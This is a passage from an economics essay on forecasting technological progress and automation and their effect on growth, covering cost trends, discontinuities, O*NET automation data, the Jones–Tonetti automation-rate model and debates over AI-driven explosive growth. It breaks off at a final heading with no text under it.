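Technologies that improve quickly are also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K rose almost in step with the speed of improvement. The logarithm of the price of computer memory chips fell by an average of 0.45 a year, and their K was 0.38, more than twice the figure for solar modules. A forecaster can be fairly sure that memory will be much cheaper in ten years, but not whether it will be thirty times cheaper or several hundred times cheaper.

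Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they increased the data behind each forecast from four yearly changes to sixteen. This supports treating these trends as stable, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if average rates of change had shifted often. At horizons beyond eleven years, however, there is some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

The choice of sample also makes the method look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This was reasonable for a study of improvement, but it means the test measures how reliably improving technologies keep improving. Someone choosing between solar and nuclear power in 1956 would not have known which would get cheaper.

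### Sudden jumps

Besides ordinary yearly shocks, a single invention may upset a forecast by bringing many decades of progress at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) searched for such cases. The researchers measured each jump as the years of progress it represented at the previous rate, minus the years that had actually passed. Suppose a machine's performance had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600. If the next record, five years later, was 800, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year jump. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point definitely departed from it.

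The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology (Grace (2020) counts 37 in her summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*). They found 39 large jumps in 15 of the trends. Only 14 of the jumps were also robust, and those came from ten events. Nuclear weapons, for example, equalled roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, equalled about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending messages across the ocean.

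Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large and robust jump. This share is closer to an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author assumes that about a third of those would pass a stricter test like AI Impacts', which would lower the share to 8%.

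Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring what the product was for. Builders can sometimes produce a jump in one feature by spending a great deal on it, as they did with the Eiffel Tower, but a jump in value for money is harder to produce. Even nuclear weapons showed no clear jump in destructive power per dollar, although AI Impacts considers the evidence on this weak. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern is relevant to economic growth, which depends on what people get for their money.

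Jumps measured in years of prior progress are much easier to find in slow-moving fields. At 2% a year, a century of progress is a sevenfold improvement. At computing's 53% a year, it is a factor of more than 10^18, which no single invention could plausibly deliver. The number of jumps also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships had eleven jumps of between 10 and 100 years if progress was linear or exponential, but none of more than ten years if it was hyperbolic. The same difficulty divides Hanson and Roodman over world output, in which Hanson sees sudden transitions and Roodman sees smooth acceleration.

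A lasting change in the rate of progress would matter more for economic growth than a single jump, and AI Impacts found several lasting changes as well. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Computing went through a similar change in the 1940s. Such changes are therefore uncommon but normal within a single technology, and a forecaster with only the earlier data would usually miss them.

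### The effort behind a steady trend

A succession of technologies produced the long decline in the price of computation. Nordhaus lists seven stages, from hand calculation through mechanical and electrical machines to vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends like this one as a series of overlapping S-curves. Each device improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if engineers have a successor ready.

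Finding successor technologies has become more expensive. Under an industry rule called Rock's law, the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, and so rises 32-fold in two decades. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time, so the investment still pays as long as customers buy enough chips to cover it.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would now take about 36 years to double transistor counts, instead of two, and counts would grow by about 2% a year. Proportionality is a simplification, because researchers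 may duplicate some of each other's work, but their number has risen too much for this to change the conclusion that growth would be far slower without the added researchers.

Moore's law held for decades partly because companies kept hiring and building. A forecaster who extends the trend also assumes, usually without saying so, that research and investment will keep growing at their past rate. Progress could slow if that growth stopped, even without a problem in the technology itself, and might speed up if research and investment grew much faster. Wright's law partly accounts for changes in spending, since an industry that makes more chips also earns more to spend on research, but the historical data can't confirm that it predicts progress accurately when spending departs from its past trend.

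The speed of the fastest supercomputers grew by 87% a year between 1993 and 2006, according to Nordhaus's 2007 article, and by 82% a year from 2007 to 2016, according to his later paper. The rate was similar in both periods and higher than for ordinary machines. But a laboratory can build a faster supercomputer by buying more processors (the leading machine in 2006 had 131,072), so the growth reflects larger purchases as well as better technology.

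### Fast computing and slow growth

The effect of falling computation prices on economic growth depends partly on computing's share of the economy, so even a perfect price forecast would leave growth uncertain. The price of computation fell by 36% a year in the decade after 1945, nearly as fast as in the boom years after 1995. But computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945, compared with 2.3% in 2000.

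To use processing power, a buyer also has to pay for the rest of the computer. In late 2005, an Intel processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The difference covered disks, ports, software and assembly, which Nordhaus thinks were probably not getting cheaper as quickly. As processing becomes a smaller share of the total price, further cuts in its price save the buyer less.

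The productivity slowdown since the mid-2000s illustrates the gap between progress in computing and growth in the wider economy. Coyle and Hampton find that the price of computation began to fall more slowly only about a decade after the slowdown started, which suggests that slower progress in computing didn't cause it. They conclude that computing power isn't holding productivity back, and that firms have more trouble with the other investments and the reorganisation needed to use it well. The timing doesn't prove their explanation, but it is evidence against the idea that economic growth simply follows the price of computation.

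Forecasters can predict from the trend, with some confidence, that computation will be much cheaper in ten years. Whether output will then grow faster depends, as Nordhaus argues in his 2017 paper, on how far cheap computation can replace labour, energy and materials. Forecasters cannot determine that from computing prices.

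## Measured automation across jobs and industries

Cheap computing can greatly raise growth only if machines take over more of the work that people do, so researchers have tried to measure automation directly. Hanson proposed a test in *Automation*, a blog post about a study he wrote with Keller Scholl. He argues that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends. If a new kind of technology were transforming the economy, jobs would be automating faster than before, or the kinds of jobs being automated would have changed.

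Either change should be noticeable before it shows up in total output. Suppose machines halve the cost of a type of clerical work that earns 1% of national income. Output would rise by about half a per cent, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year, but asking the clerks about their jobs would reveal the change at once.

### Twenty years of reports on jobs

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the work in hundreds of occupations. One survey question asks how automated a job is, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The paper uses 1,505 expert reports on 832 types of job from 1999 to 2019. With fewer than two reports per job on average, researchers can compare an earlier date with a later one but can't track changes from year to year.

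They then looked for the best predictors of a job's reported automation. Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation between jobs. A set of 25 ordinary job features, selected from 251, explained about 55%, and the other measures added little to it. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work. Another predictor was the importance of repeating the same tasks.

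The comparison somewhat overstates how well the 25 features predict automation. Choosing the best 25 from a list of 251 improves the fit, and having one's pace set by a machine is already partly a description of an automated job. The best predictors stayed the same for twenty years, which is more important for detecting a new kind of automation. If machine learning had begun to automate different work, repetition and machine pacing should have become worse predictors of which jobs were automated.

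Scholl and Hanson also found no significant change in the average level of automation, even though job features shifted over the same period in ways that should have raised reported automation by about a third of a standard deviation. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson suggests that jobs became more suitable for automation because machines had taken over neighbouring tasks, but that should have raised reported automation too. Perhaps people came to expect more of a job before they called it automated. Hanson accepts that automation may have increased greatly if standards drifted in this way. The stable pattern is better evidence than the flat average, because a general drift in standards would lower every job's score without changing which jobs score highest.

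Other researchers found signs of acceleration in narrower data. *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (Aaronson and Phelan, 2020) concludes that automation of low-wage work sped up after the financial crisis and spread to more kinds of jobs, reducing employment in routine work, both mental and manual. *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future* (Graetz, 2020) presents evidence that automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks in recent decades. Hanson allows for effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots, so automation could have accelerated among low-wage jobs even though he found no change across all jobs together.

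### Evidence since 2019

Scholl and Hanson's data end three years before ChatGPT brought large language models into wide use, so they can't reflect any effect of these models. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to his post saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had not changed the results much, but Hanson gave no figures.

*Predicting Job Automation* (Sampson 2024) compared the 2011 and May 2023 O\*NET databases, using 397 occupations updated since 2016. Reported automation rose in 38% of them and fell in 61%, with an average fall of 0.12 points on the five-point scale. It seems unlikely that American jobs became less automated over those years. Sampson suggests that standards for what counts as automation rose, as in Hanson's caveat. A worker might once have counted a word processor as automation and now regard it as ordinary equipment.

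His other explanation is that jobs drop out of the survey when machines take them over completely. The number of US telephone operators fell by 90% between 2001 and 2017, and the survey doesn't cover the machines that replaced them. Suppose half the workers in an occupation rate their jobs 4 and the other half rate theirs 2, for an average of 3. If machines then replace the first group, the average falls to 2, even though more of the work is automated than before.

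Sampson also checked the best-known forecast of automation, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They had labelled 70 occupations by hand as computerisable or not, then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702. They concluded that about 47% of US employment was at high risk. Frey and Osborne's scores explained about 10% of the variation in automation in 2023, whereas the 2011 automation ratings alone explained 46%. The scores alone explained none of the change between 2011 and 2023.

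Jobs with low ratings in 2011 tended to rise relative to the others. Sampson wonders whether AI was moving into skilled work, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. Each rating typically comes from about 30 workers, so some jobs score too low by chance and will usually score higher the next time.

Newer studies suggest that language models suit different jobs from earlier machines, which is the kind of change Scholl and Hanson looked for. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scores for older forms of computerisation with scores for language models across 417 occupations, and finds that the models are now as able to automate satisfying and meaningful jobs as unsatisfying ones. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matches skills written for AI agents and shared on the programming site GitHub to O\*NET tasks. The skills cover nearly the full range of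 occupations, though most came from early adopters with technical expertise. Neither study measures how much work employers have handed over to AI, because the first concerns what models could do and the second what enthusiasts have tried.

### The automation rate

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. Their March 2026 version is marked preliminary, with a warning that the numbers may change. They treat each industry as a fixed set of tasks, each of which either people or machines perform, and define the automation rate as

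x = share of all tasks that machines take over in a year / share that people still perform

The automation rate is the share of tasks still done by people that machines take over in a year. If machines do 40 tasks out of 100 and take over 1.2 more during a year, the rate is 1.2 / 60, or 2%. At a steady rate, machines take over fewer tasks each year because fewer are left. In US private business, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950, and the rate has averaged 1.7% a year since then. These figures imply that machines did about 80% of the tasks by 2023, and that the number they took over each year fell from about 1.1 per 100 tasks to 0.3.

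The table gives the estimates for private business as a whole and for five industries. The last two columns are lower bounds, which depend on assumptions explained below.

| Sector | Period | Automation rate (% a year) | Machines' lead over people in productivity growth (points a year) | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
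| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

The rate for private business has stayed near 2% since 1950, slowing slightly after 2000. In software it rose to more than 4%. The data end in 2017, before language models could write useful programs, and the industry category also includes other kinds of publishing, so the rise may not be an early sign of AI.

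### From automation to growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the act of automating a task adds nothing to productivity. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so nothing is gained on the day of the switch. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives the equation

TFP growth = b + s · (m − h)

where m is the yearly improvement of machines at the tasks they perform and h is the improvement of people at theirs. (This is narrower than labour productivity, which also rises when workers get better machines.) The share of income that goes to capital is s, and b is h plus any productivity growth from other sources.

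To estimate b, Jones and Tonetti start from the growth of labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per unit of labour, adjusted for labour's share of income. It grew by 2.3% a year in private business. Part of this growth came from automation, because people with fewer tasks could put more work into each. This effect is at least x / (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With x = 1.7 and σ = 0.3, which makes tasks strong complements, the effect is 1.7 / 0.7, or 2.4 points. That leaves at most −0.1 points for b. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so machines' faster improvement must have contributed about 1.3 points. Dividing this by capital's average share of 0.35 gives machines a lead of 3.6 points a year, calculated from unrounded figures.

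The calculation also assumes that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average task people still performed. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines. The assumption is plausible on average, since firms save most by automating expensive work. But if firms often start with small, easy tasks, the method overstates how much labour automation freed, and machines' true lead could be smaller.

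To find out how much growth depended on automating new tasks, Jones and Tonetti imagine that no more tasks were automated after 1950. They keep historical rates for the average improvement of machines at automated tasks, the average improvement of people at the remaining ones, other productivity growth, and the growth of capital and labour. Only capital's share of income changes the result.

When tasks are complementary, work that becomes very cheap earns a shrinking share of income, as computing has since about 2000. Capital's total share didn't collapse, because machines kept taking on new tasks, and it stood at 42% in 2023. If machines had taken on no new tasks, capital's share would have fallen to almost zero, and further improvement in machines would barely have mattered. TFP growth would have averaged about 0.2% a year instead of 1.2%, a loss of 87%, and over 73 years TFP would have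 risen by about 12% instead of more than doubling.

This shows how strongly the model's growth depends on extending automation to new tasks, but it is a poor estimate of what would have happened. Inventors who could not automate more tasks would have worked on other things, such as better hand tools or better ways of organising people, and Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted. The date of the freeze also matters. The industries frozen in 1987 lose a smaller share of their growth mainly because they have had less time to fall behind.

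Jones and Tonetti's main estimate of automation's contribution to growth changed considerably between January and February. In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), the loss from freezing automation was 134% of TFP growth, which is possible because their estimate of b was negative. By February the estimated contribution was "around half" of growth, according to Balsinde's (2026) summary of their talk. The contribution also depends on how automation is defined, and is zero if the term covers only the moment of switching.

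### Estimates from an AI research tool

Official statistics supply most of the numbers in this calculation, but not the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti call their estimate of it a "heroic measurement". They considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature, then used OpenAI's Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches and summarises sources. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in an industry that people could in principle perform. They then asked what percentage of each task was automated at intervals of about ten years, and averaged the answers.

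The results for private business depend heavily on this rate and on σ.

| Assumption | Machines' lead (points a year, at least) | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (March baseline) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 (January baseline) | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 | not given |

The lead stays large for all three values of σ, but halving the automation rate nearly removes it. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in this case, but by their formula, a lead of 0.1 points multiplied by a capital share of 0.35 could account for only 3 or 4% of TFP growth. In software, the lower bound on the lead becomes negative. Because these are lower bounds, a low automation rate would leave it unclear whether machines improved quickly or slowly.

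The estimates could well be off by half. The tool made hundreds of judgements about each industry, many about workplaces of decades ago that few people documented. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?* points out that the texts used to train language models reflect what people happened to record, preserve and digitise. A model with little evidence for a given year may interpolate between better-documented years, which would make automation look steadier than it was. The instructions also contain mistakes, such as a reference in the motor vehicle instructions to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, evidently left over from agriculture.

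The tool has an advantage over O\*NET because it can apply today's idea of automation to every year, whereas each year's survey respondents use their own. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to estimate the error, and they mention Google's Gemini as a check in their January slides. Agreement between runs would suggest that random errors are small, but models trained on similar texts could share the same bias.

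Official data alone support the direction of their account. Between 1950 and 2023, capital-augmenting productivity in private business fell by 1.0% a year while labour-augmenting productivity rose by 2.3%. This is what we would expect if automation spread capital over more tasks and concentrated people on fewer. But the data cannot establish whether machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year or half that.

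### What an independent measure would need

An independent measure would need a fixed definition of automation and dated evidence such as equipment records, job manuals and time studies. Several raters should independently apply that definition to each task, without seeing the AI tool's answers. They should also track tasks that disappear from human jobs, which O\*NET loses, and new tasks, which Jones and Tonetti leave out by requiring every task to have existed in 1950. If people have moved into work that nobody did in 1950, a fixed list of tasks will overstate how far work has been automated.

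It would also need many more tasks. Machines' lead falls to zero at an automation rate of about 0.8% a year. If people still do 30 tasks on a list of 100, machines would take over about five of them in ten years at a rate of 1.7%, and about two at 0.8%. The central result would then depend on whether two or three tasks were automated, which raters could easily disagree about.

Parts of such a measure already exist. Anderson, Beede and colleagues (2022) describe a Census Bureau survey that asked more than 300,000 US firms about five technologies, including AI and robotics, and found low adoption. Asking firms directly avoids many of the problems with searching old texts, but the survey recorded the use of technologies, not the tasks they performed. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) identifies O\*NET tasks in job advertisements, which could allow much more frequent updates.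 However, advertisements describe work that employers still want people to do, so a task might disappear from them for reasons other than automation.

### Steady automation and steady growth

Steady automation does not rule out a change in growth, because growth has changed before without a visible change in automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automation rate stayed near 2% after 1950, yet in Crafts and Woltjer's accounts TFP growth fell from 2.2% a year in 1960–73 to 0.5% in 1973–89. Scholl and Hanson's predictors of automation also stayed the same between 1999 and 2019, although productivity growth slowed after 2004.

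A rise in the automation rate would be more informative, but its effect on growth would take time. In Jones and Tonetti's equation, automation raises growth by increasing the share of work that benefits from improving machines. If capital's share rose by ten percentage points and machines kept their lead of 3.6 points a year, TFP growth would rise by only 0.36 points. The rise would be much larger if machines also began to improve faster. A forecaster therefore needs to watch both the number of tasks machines take over and the speed at which they get better at them. (Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth use the same uncertain history to set both.)

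The existing series could easily miss the first years of a break. Estimates made ten years apart would average those years with the ones before. If the automation rate doubled from 2% to 4% in the last two years of a decade, the average for the decade would be only 2.4%. O\*NET would be slow to show a break because it doesn't update every occupation at once. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release updated the part of the survey that includes the automation question for 177 of the 912 occupations with survey data. If every job had become half a point more automated just before that update, the database average would have risen by only 0.1 points, less than the fall Sampson found.

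Gradual change would be even harder to see. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure how well language models handle over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that the models had mostly improved continuously across many tasks, with few abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If use of the models follows the same pattern, many jobs will each change a little at first, and a five-point scale may show almost no change.

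Scholl and Hanson's predictors may therefore give an earlier warning than any average. If workers in jobs with little repetition and no machine pacing began to report more automation relative to workers in other jobs, Scholl and Hanson's model would start to fail. Researchers could detect this using only the newly surveyed occupations, even if workers' standards continued to rise.

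## Models of how a fast sector changes the whole economy

Forecasters need a model to work out how improving machines affect total output, even if they know exactly how fast the machines are improving and how much work they do. Economists who build such models agree that one sector can improve very fast for decades while overall growth stays the same, but they disagree about what would make the rest of the economy speed up. Much of the disagreement concerns the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace one input or task with another.

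### Labour and information capital

Nordhaus uses a model with only two inputs. Information capital improves quickly, while labour, which stands in for everything else, does not. Output is

Y = F(A · K, L)

where K is the stock of information capital, A is its productivity and L is labour. People save a fixed fraction of output and use it to build more capital. If α is the share of income that goes to capital, output grows at the rate

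g(Y) = α · [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) · g(L)

Progress in A therefore matters in proportion to α. As information capital becomes abundant, people use more of it but pay less for each unit, so α can rise or fall. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant, then

α / (1 − α) = constant · (A · K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

The table shows an example in which capital starts with a third of income, A improves by 10% a year and the number of workers stays fixed. The second column gives capital's share of income after effective capital per worker (A · K / L) has grown about 33,000-fold.

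| Elasticity σ | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4% | falls to zero |
| 1 | 33% | 5% a year |
| 1.25 | 80% | rises without limit |

When σ is below one, workers become the scarce input and extra computers add less and less. Nothing in the model makes labour itself more productive, so growth in output per head eventually stops. When σ is exactly one, capital's share stays constant, and growth is constant in the long run.

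When σ is above one, capital eventually earns nearly all income, and the economy consists of information capital producing more information capital. The growth rate then doubles about every seven years, as A does. Output is still finite at every date, unlike on the hyperbolic curve Roodman fitted to world output.

Nordhaus simulated the third case, with σ = 1.25, constant labour and 10% annual improvement. Growth rose beyond any normal range after about 70 years. It took this long because capital's share rises slowly when σ is only a little above one. For that share to go from 33% to 80% of income, effective capital per worker must grow 33,000-fold (see table), which takes more than 70 years even at 15% a year. With σ = 2, it would need to grow only 64-fold, which would take about 30 years at the same rate. A forecaster who was sure that σ exceeded one, but not by how much, would therefore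 have little idea of the date.

In this simulation, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but total income grows so fast that wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80. Hanson reached a gloomier result for wages in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, and wages rise because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, while the economy grows at least ten times as fast as before.

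The two models differ on wages because Nordhaus treats labour as a separate input that always has some use of its own, while in Hanson's model nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job. Hanson also assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of the state of the economy, so none of the acceleration in his model comes from faster research.

### Spending and Baumol's cost disease

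Cheap information can also affect growth by changing what people buy. Nordhaus imagines an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. If productivity grows by 20% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts, and people start by spending a tenth of their income on information, total output initially grows by 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9% a year.

The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to the falling price of information. If the elasticity of substitution between information and the other good is 0.5, information's share of spending falls to 2% within twenty years and growth slows to 1.4%. If the elasticity is 1.5, the share rises to 38% and growth reaches 8.3%.

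The slowdown is known as Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. Industries whose productivity barely grows become relatively expensive, take a rising share of spending and slow average productivity growth. Benjamin Jones gives farming as an example in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine, but corn is now so cheap that this adds little to GDP. Agriculture's share of American output has fallen from about half to around 2%.

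Nordhaus calls the opposite case, where spending shifts towards the fast sector, Baumol's cost euphoria. Growth can then approach the rate of the fastest sector (20% in the example) but can't exceed it, because in this version of the model the extra output does not become capital that produces still more. Only substitution in production can make growth rise without limit.

### Weak links

Real economies involve thousands of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each task is a weak link, meaning that output requires it. They measure how much this matters by asking what would happen if machines could suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts.

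Their model adds up one term for each task, in which the quantity of the task is raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. The total is output raised to the same power, and each term's share of the total equals that task's share of all costs. When σ is below one, the power is negative, so a task that machines perform in infinite quantity contributes zero to the total. If the newly unlimited tasks had a cost share of s, the total shrinks to 1 − s of what it was. Solving for output gives

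new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to three cases.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour (s = 1/3) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti treat half of all labour as cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. With their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by just 19% (they report 18%). Even if production were unlimited for 95% of tasks, output would be less than four times as high, because people would still have to do the rest.

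However, the formula leaves out what displaced workers could produce in other jobs, because it holds the output of every other task fixed. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double, and the gain from unlimited cognitive work would rise from 19% to about 48%. Programmers would need time to retrain as nurses or electricians, so the true gain might be close to 19% at first and grow as people changed jobs.

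### Two simulations of further automation

In these calculations, the list of tasks that machines can do is fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which the list grows. Research uses some of each year's output and produces ideas, which make machines better. Better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research, and the resulting output allows more research.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the lead Jones and Tonetti estimated for American private business since 1950. Growth in income per head rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than on the old trend.

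In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so the 2060 date assumes a jump in growth that has not happened.

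The slow result of the first simulation is also fragile. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ. If Φ is above one, growth explodes even with a constant population. If it is below one, growth in income per head eventually settles at

Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of population. The first simulation has Φ = 0.95 and n = 1%, so growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though the economy approaches that rate very slowly. In the second simulation Φ is 2.06.

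Because 0.95 is so close to one, small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for estimating Φ:

Φ ≈ (h + x / (1 − σ)) / g

Here h is how much people improve at their tasks each year (0.5%), x is the automation rate (1.7%) and g is the initial growth rate of output (3%). With σ = 0.3, the shortcut gives 0.98. Raising σ to 0.5 gives 1.3, so growth would explode. Halving the automation rate instead gives 0.57, and growth in income per head would settle at 1.3% a year, slower than today. The automation rate came from an AI research tool and could well be wrong by that much, so plausible errors in the inputs can move the model's long-run forecast from slow growth to explosive growth.

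### The feedback through ideas

Kremer's theory, in which more output led to more people and more ideas, relies on the same kind of feedback. Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Labour and technology were also accumulable until about 1880, because more output led to a larger population. If doubling all the accumulable inputs more than doubles output, growth tends to accelerate.

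This can be checked with a simple formula for output:

Y = T · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

T is the level of technology. Ideas get harder to find, so T rises more slowly than research effort. With the values Jones and Tonetti use, doubling research effort eventually raises T by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Suppose output doubles and people put the same fraction of it into machines and research as before.

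| | Effect of more machines | Effect of better technology | Effect of more labour | Output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population grows with output | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.5 |
| Population does not respond to output | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Machines do all the work of people | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.5 |

In the first row, doubling the inputs raises output 2.5-fold, so each round of growth is faster than the last. The second row describes rich countries since birth rates began to fall in the late nineteenth century. Output there rises only 1.6-fold, less than the initial doubling, so the feedback fades.

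Growth can still continue in the second case if the number of researchers keeps rising for other reasons, as it did throughout the twentieth century. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains recent steady economic growth. If it does, economic growth should slow as population growth slows, so he takes stagnation as seriously as explosive growth.

Machines that could do everything people do, including research, would restore the feedback between output and ideas. More output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, as additional people once did. Davidson argues that acceleration should then be the default expectation, because growth did accelerate when this feedback worked through population.

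In the simple formula, growth can accelerate without full automation. If machines took over work that earns half of all wages, doubling the accumulable inputs would exactly double output, and any further automation would start an acceleration. But this formula uses an elasticity of substitution of one between capital and labour. With weak links, the remaining human tasks take a growing share of costs, so partial automation can raise growth for a while but only full automation can sustain explosive growth. Davidson's argument therefore gives much less reason to expect explosive growth from machines that can't do a few essential jobs than from machines that replace people almost completely.

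In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave three reasons why growth might become about ten times as fast. AI workers would bring back the increasing returns in the first row of the table, their number could grow much faster than a human population, and automating many tasks quickly would itself raise output greatly. After considering nine objections, they reached a similarly qualified conclusion, that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour but that high confidence was unwarranted. Regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation remained open questions.

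Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built similar feedback into a simulation called GATE (2025). Investment pays for computing power, which together with better algorithms automates more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested. The model also includes the costs of expanding investment quickly. Users can change the assumptions to see which ones affect the results most, but the simulation doesn't provide evidence for any of them.

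### Bottlenecks and small estimates

In his review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones calls growth of 30% a year very unlikely. He questions Davidson's use of the past tenfold rise in growth, from 0.3% to 3% a year, as a precedent. Jones argues that the ratio depends on the starting rate (it would be a hundredfold from 0.03%), whereas the increase is about three percentage points in either case. By this reasoning, the past is a precedent for a rise of about three points, far less than the rise needed to reach 30%.

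Davidson accepts part of this criticism, so he relies less on the ratio. But he notes that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to rule out growth of 3%, and would have been wrong. This is a good reply to the claim that history makes explosive growth impossible, but it does little to show that explosive growth is likely.

Jones's practical objections are stronger. At 30% growth a year, people would be about 700 times as rich after 25 years, while Americans today are only about 100 times as rich as people at the edge of starvation. Firms would have to scrap and replace most of their equipment within a few years. The owners of the old equipment, and the workers trained to use it, would try to stop them.

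He also doubts that more machines would help much with many things people want. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, but more cars would not get anyone across town sooner, and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires new inventions. Research also has bottlenecks. Even if a machine comes up with a theory quickly, testing it may require an experiment that takes years to build.

Davidson answers that large gains are possible with goods that already exist. If everyone consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year, average output would be about 100 times higher, a level the world could reach in 18 years at 30% growth. This is not very convincing, because rich people spend much of their money on other people's time and on homes in the best places, and neither becomes plentiful when output rises. He is more convincing when he argues that AI systems with expert knowledge could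 give everyone medical advice, teaching and legal help, and could guide less skilled workers through difficult jobs, without much new infrastructure. He concedes that such services would eventually become so cheap that they mattered less to GDP, as corn did, but expects large gains first.

Estimates for the near future are much smaller. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical assumptions and got 0.7 points a year. Over the decade, AI would raise TFP by at most 1% on the first estimate and about 7% on the second, so there is little agreement even about AI's ordinary effects. Neither estimate is much help in forecasting explosive growth, which would depend on machines doing far more of the work, including research.

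### Does a low elasticity assume its conclusion?

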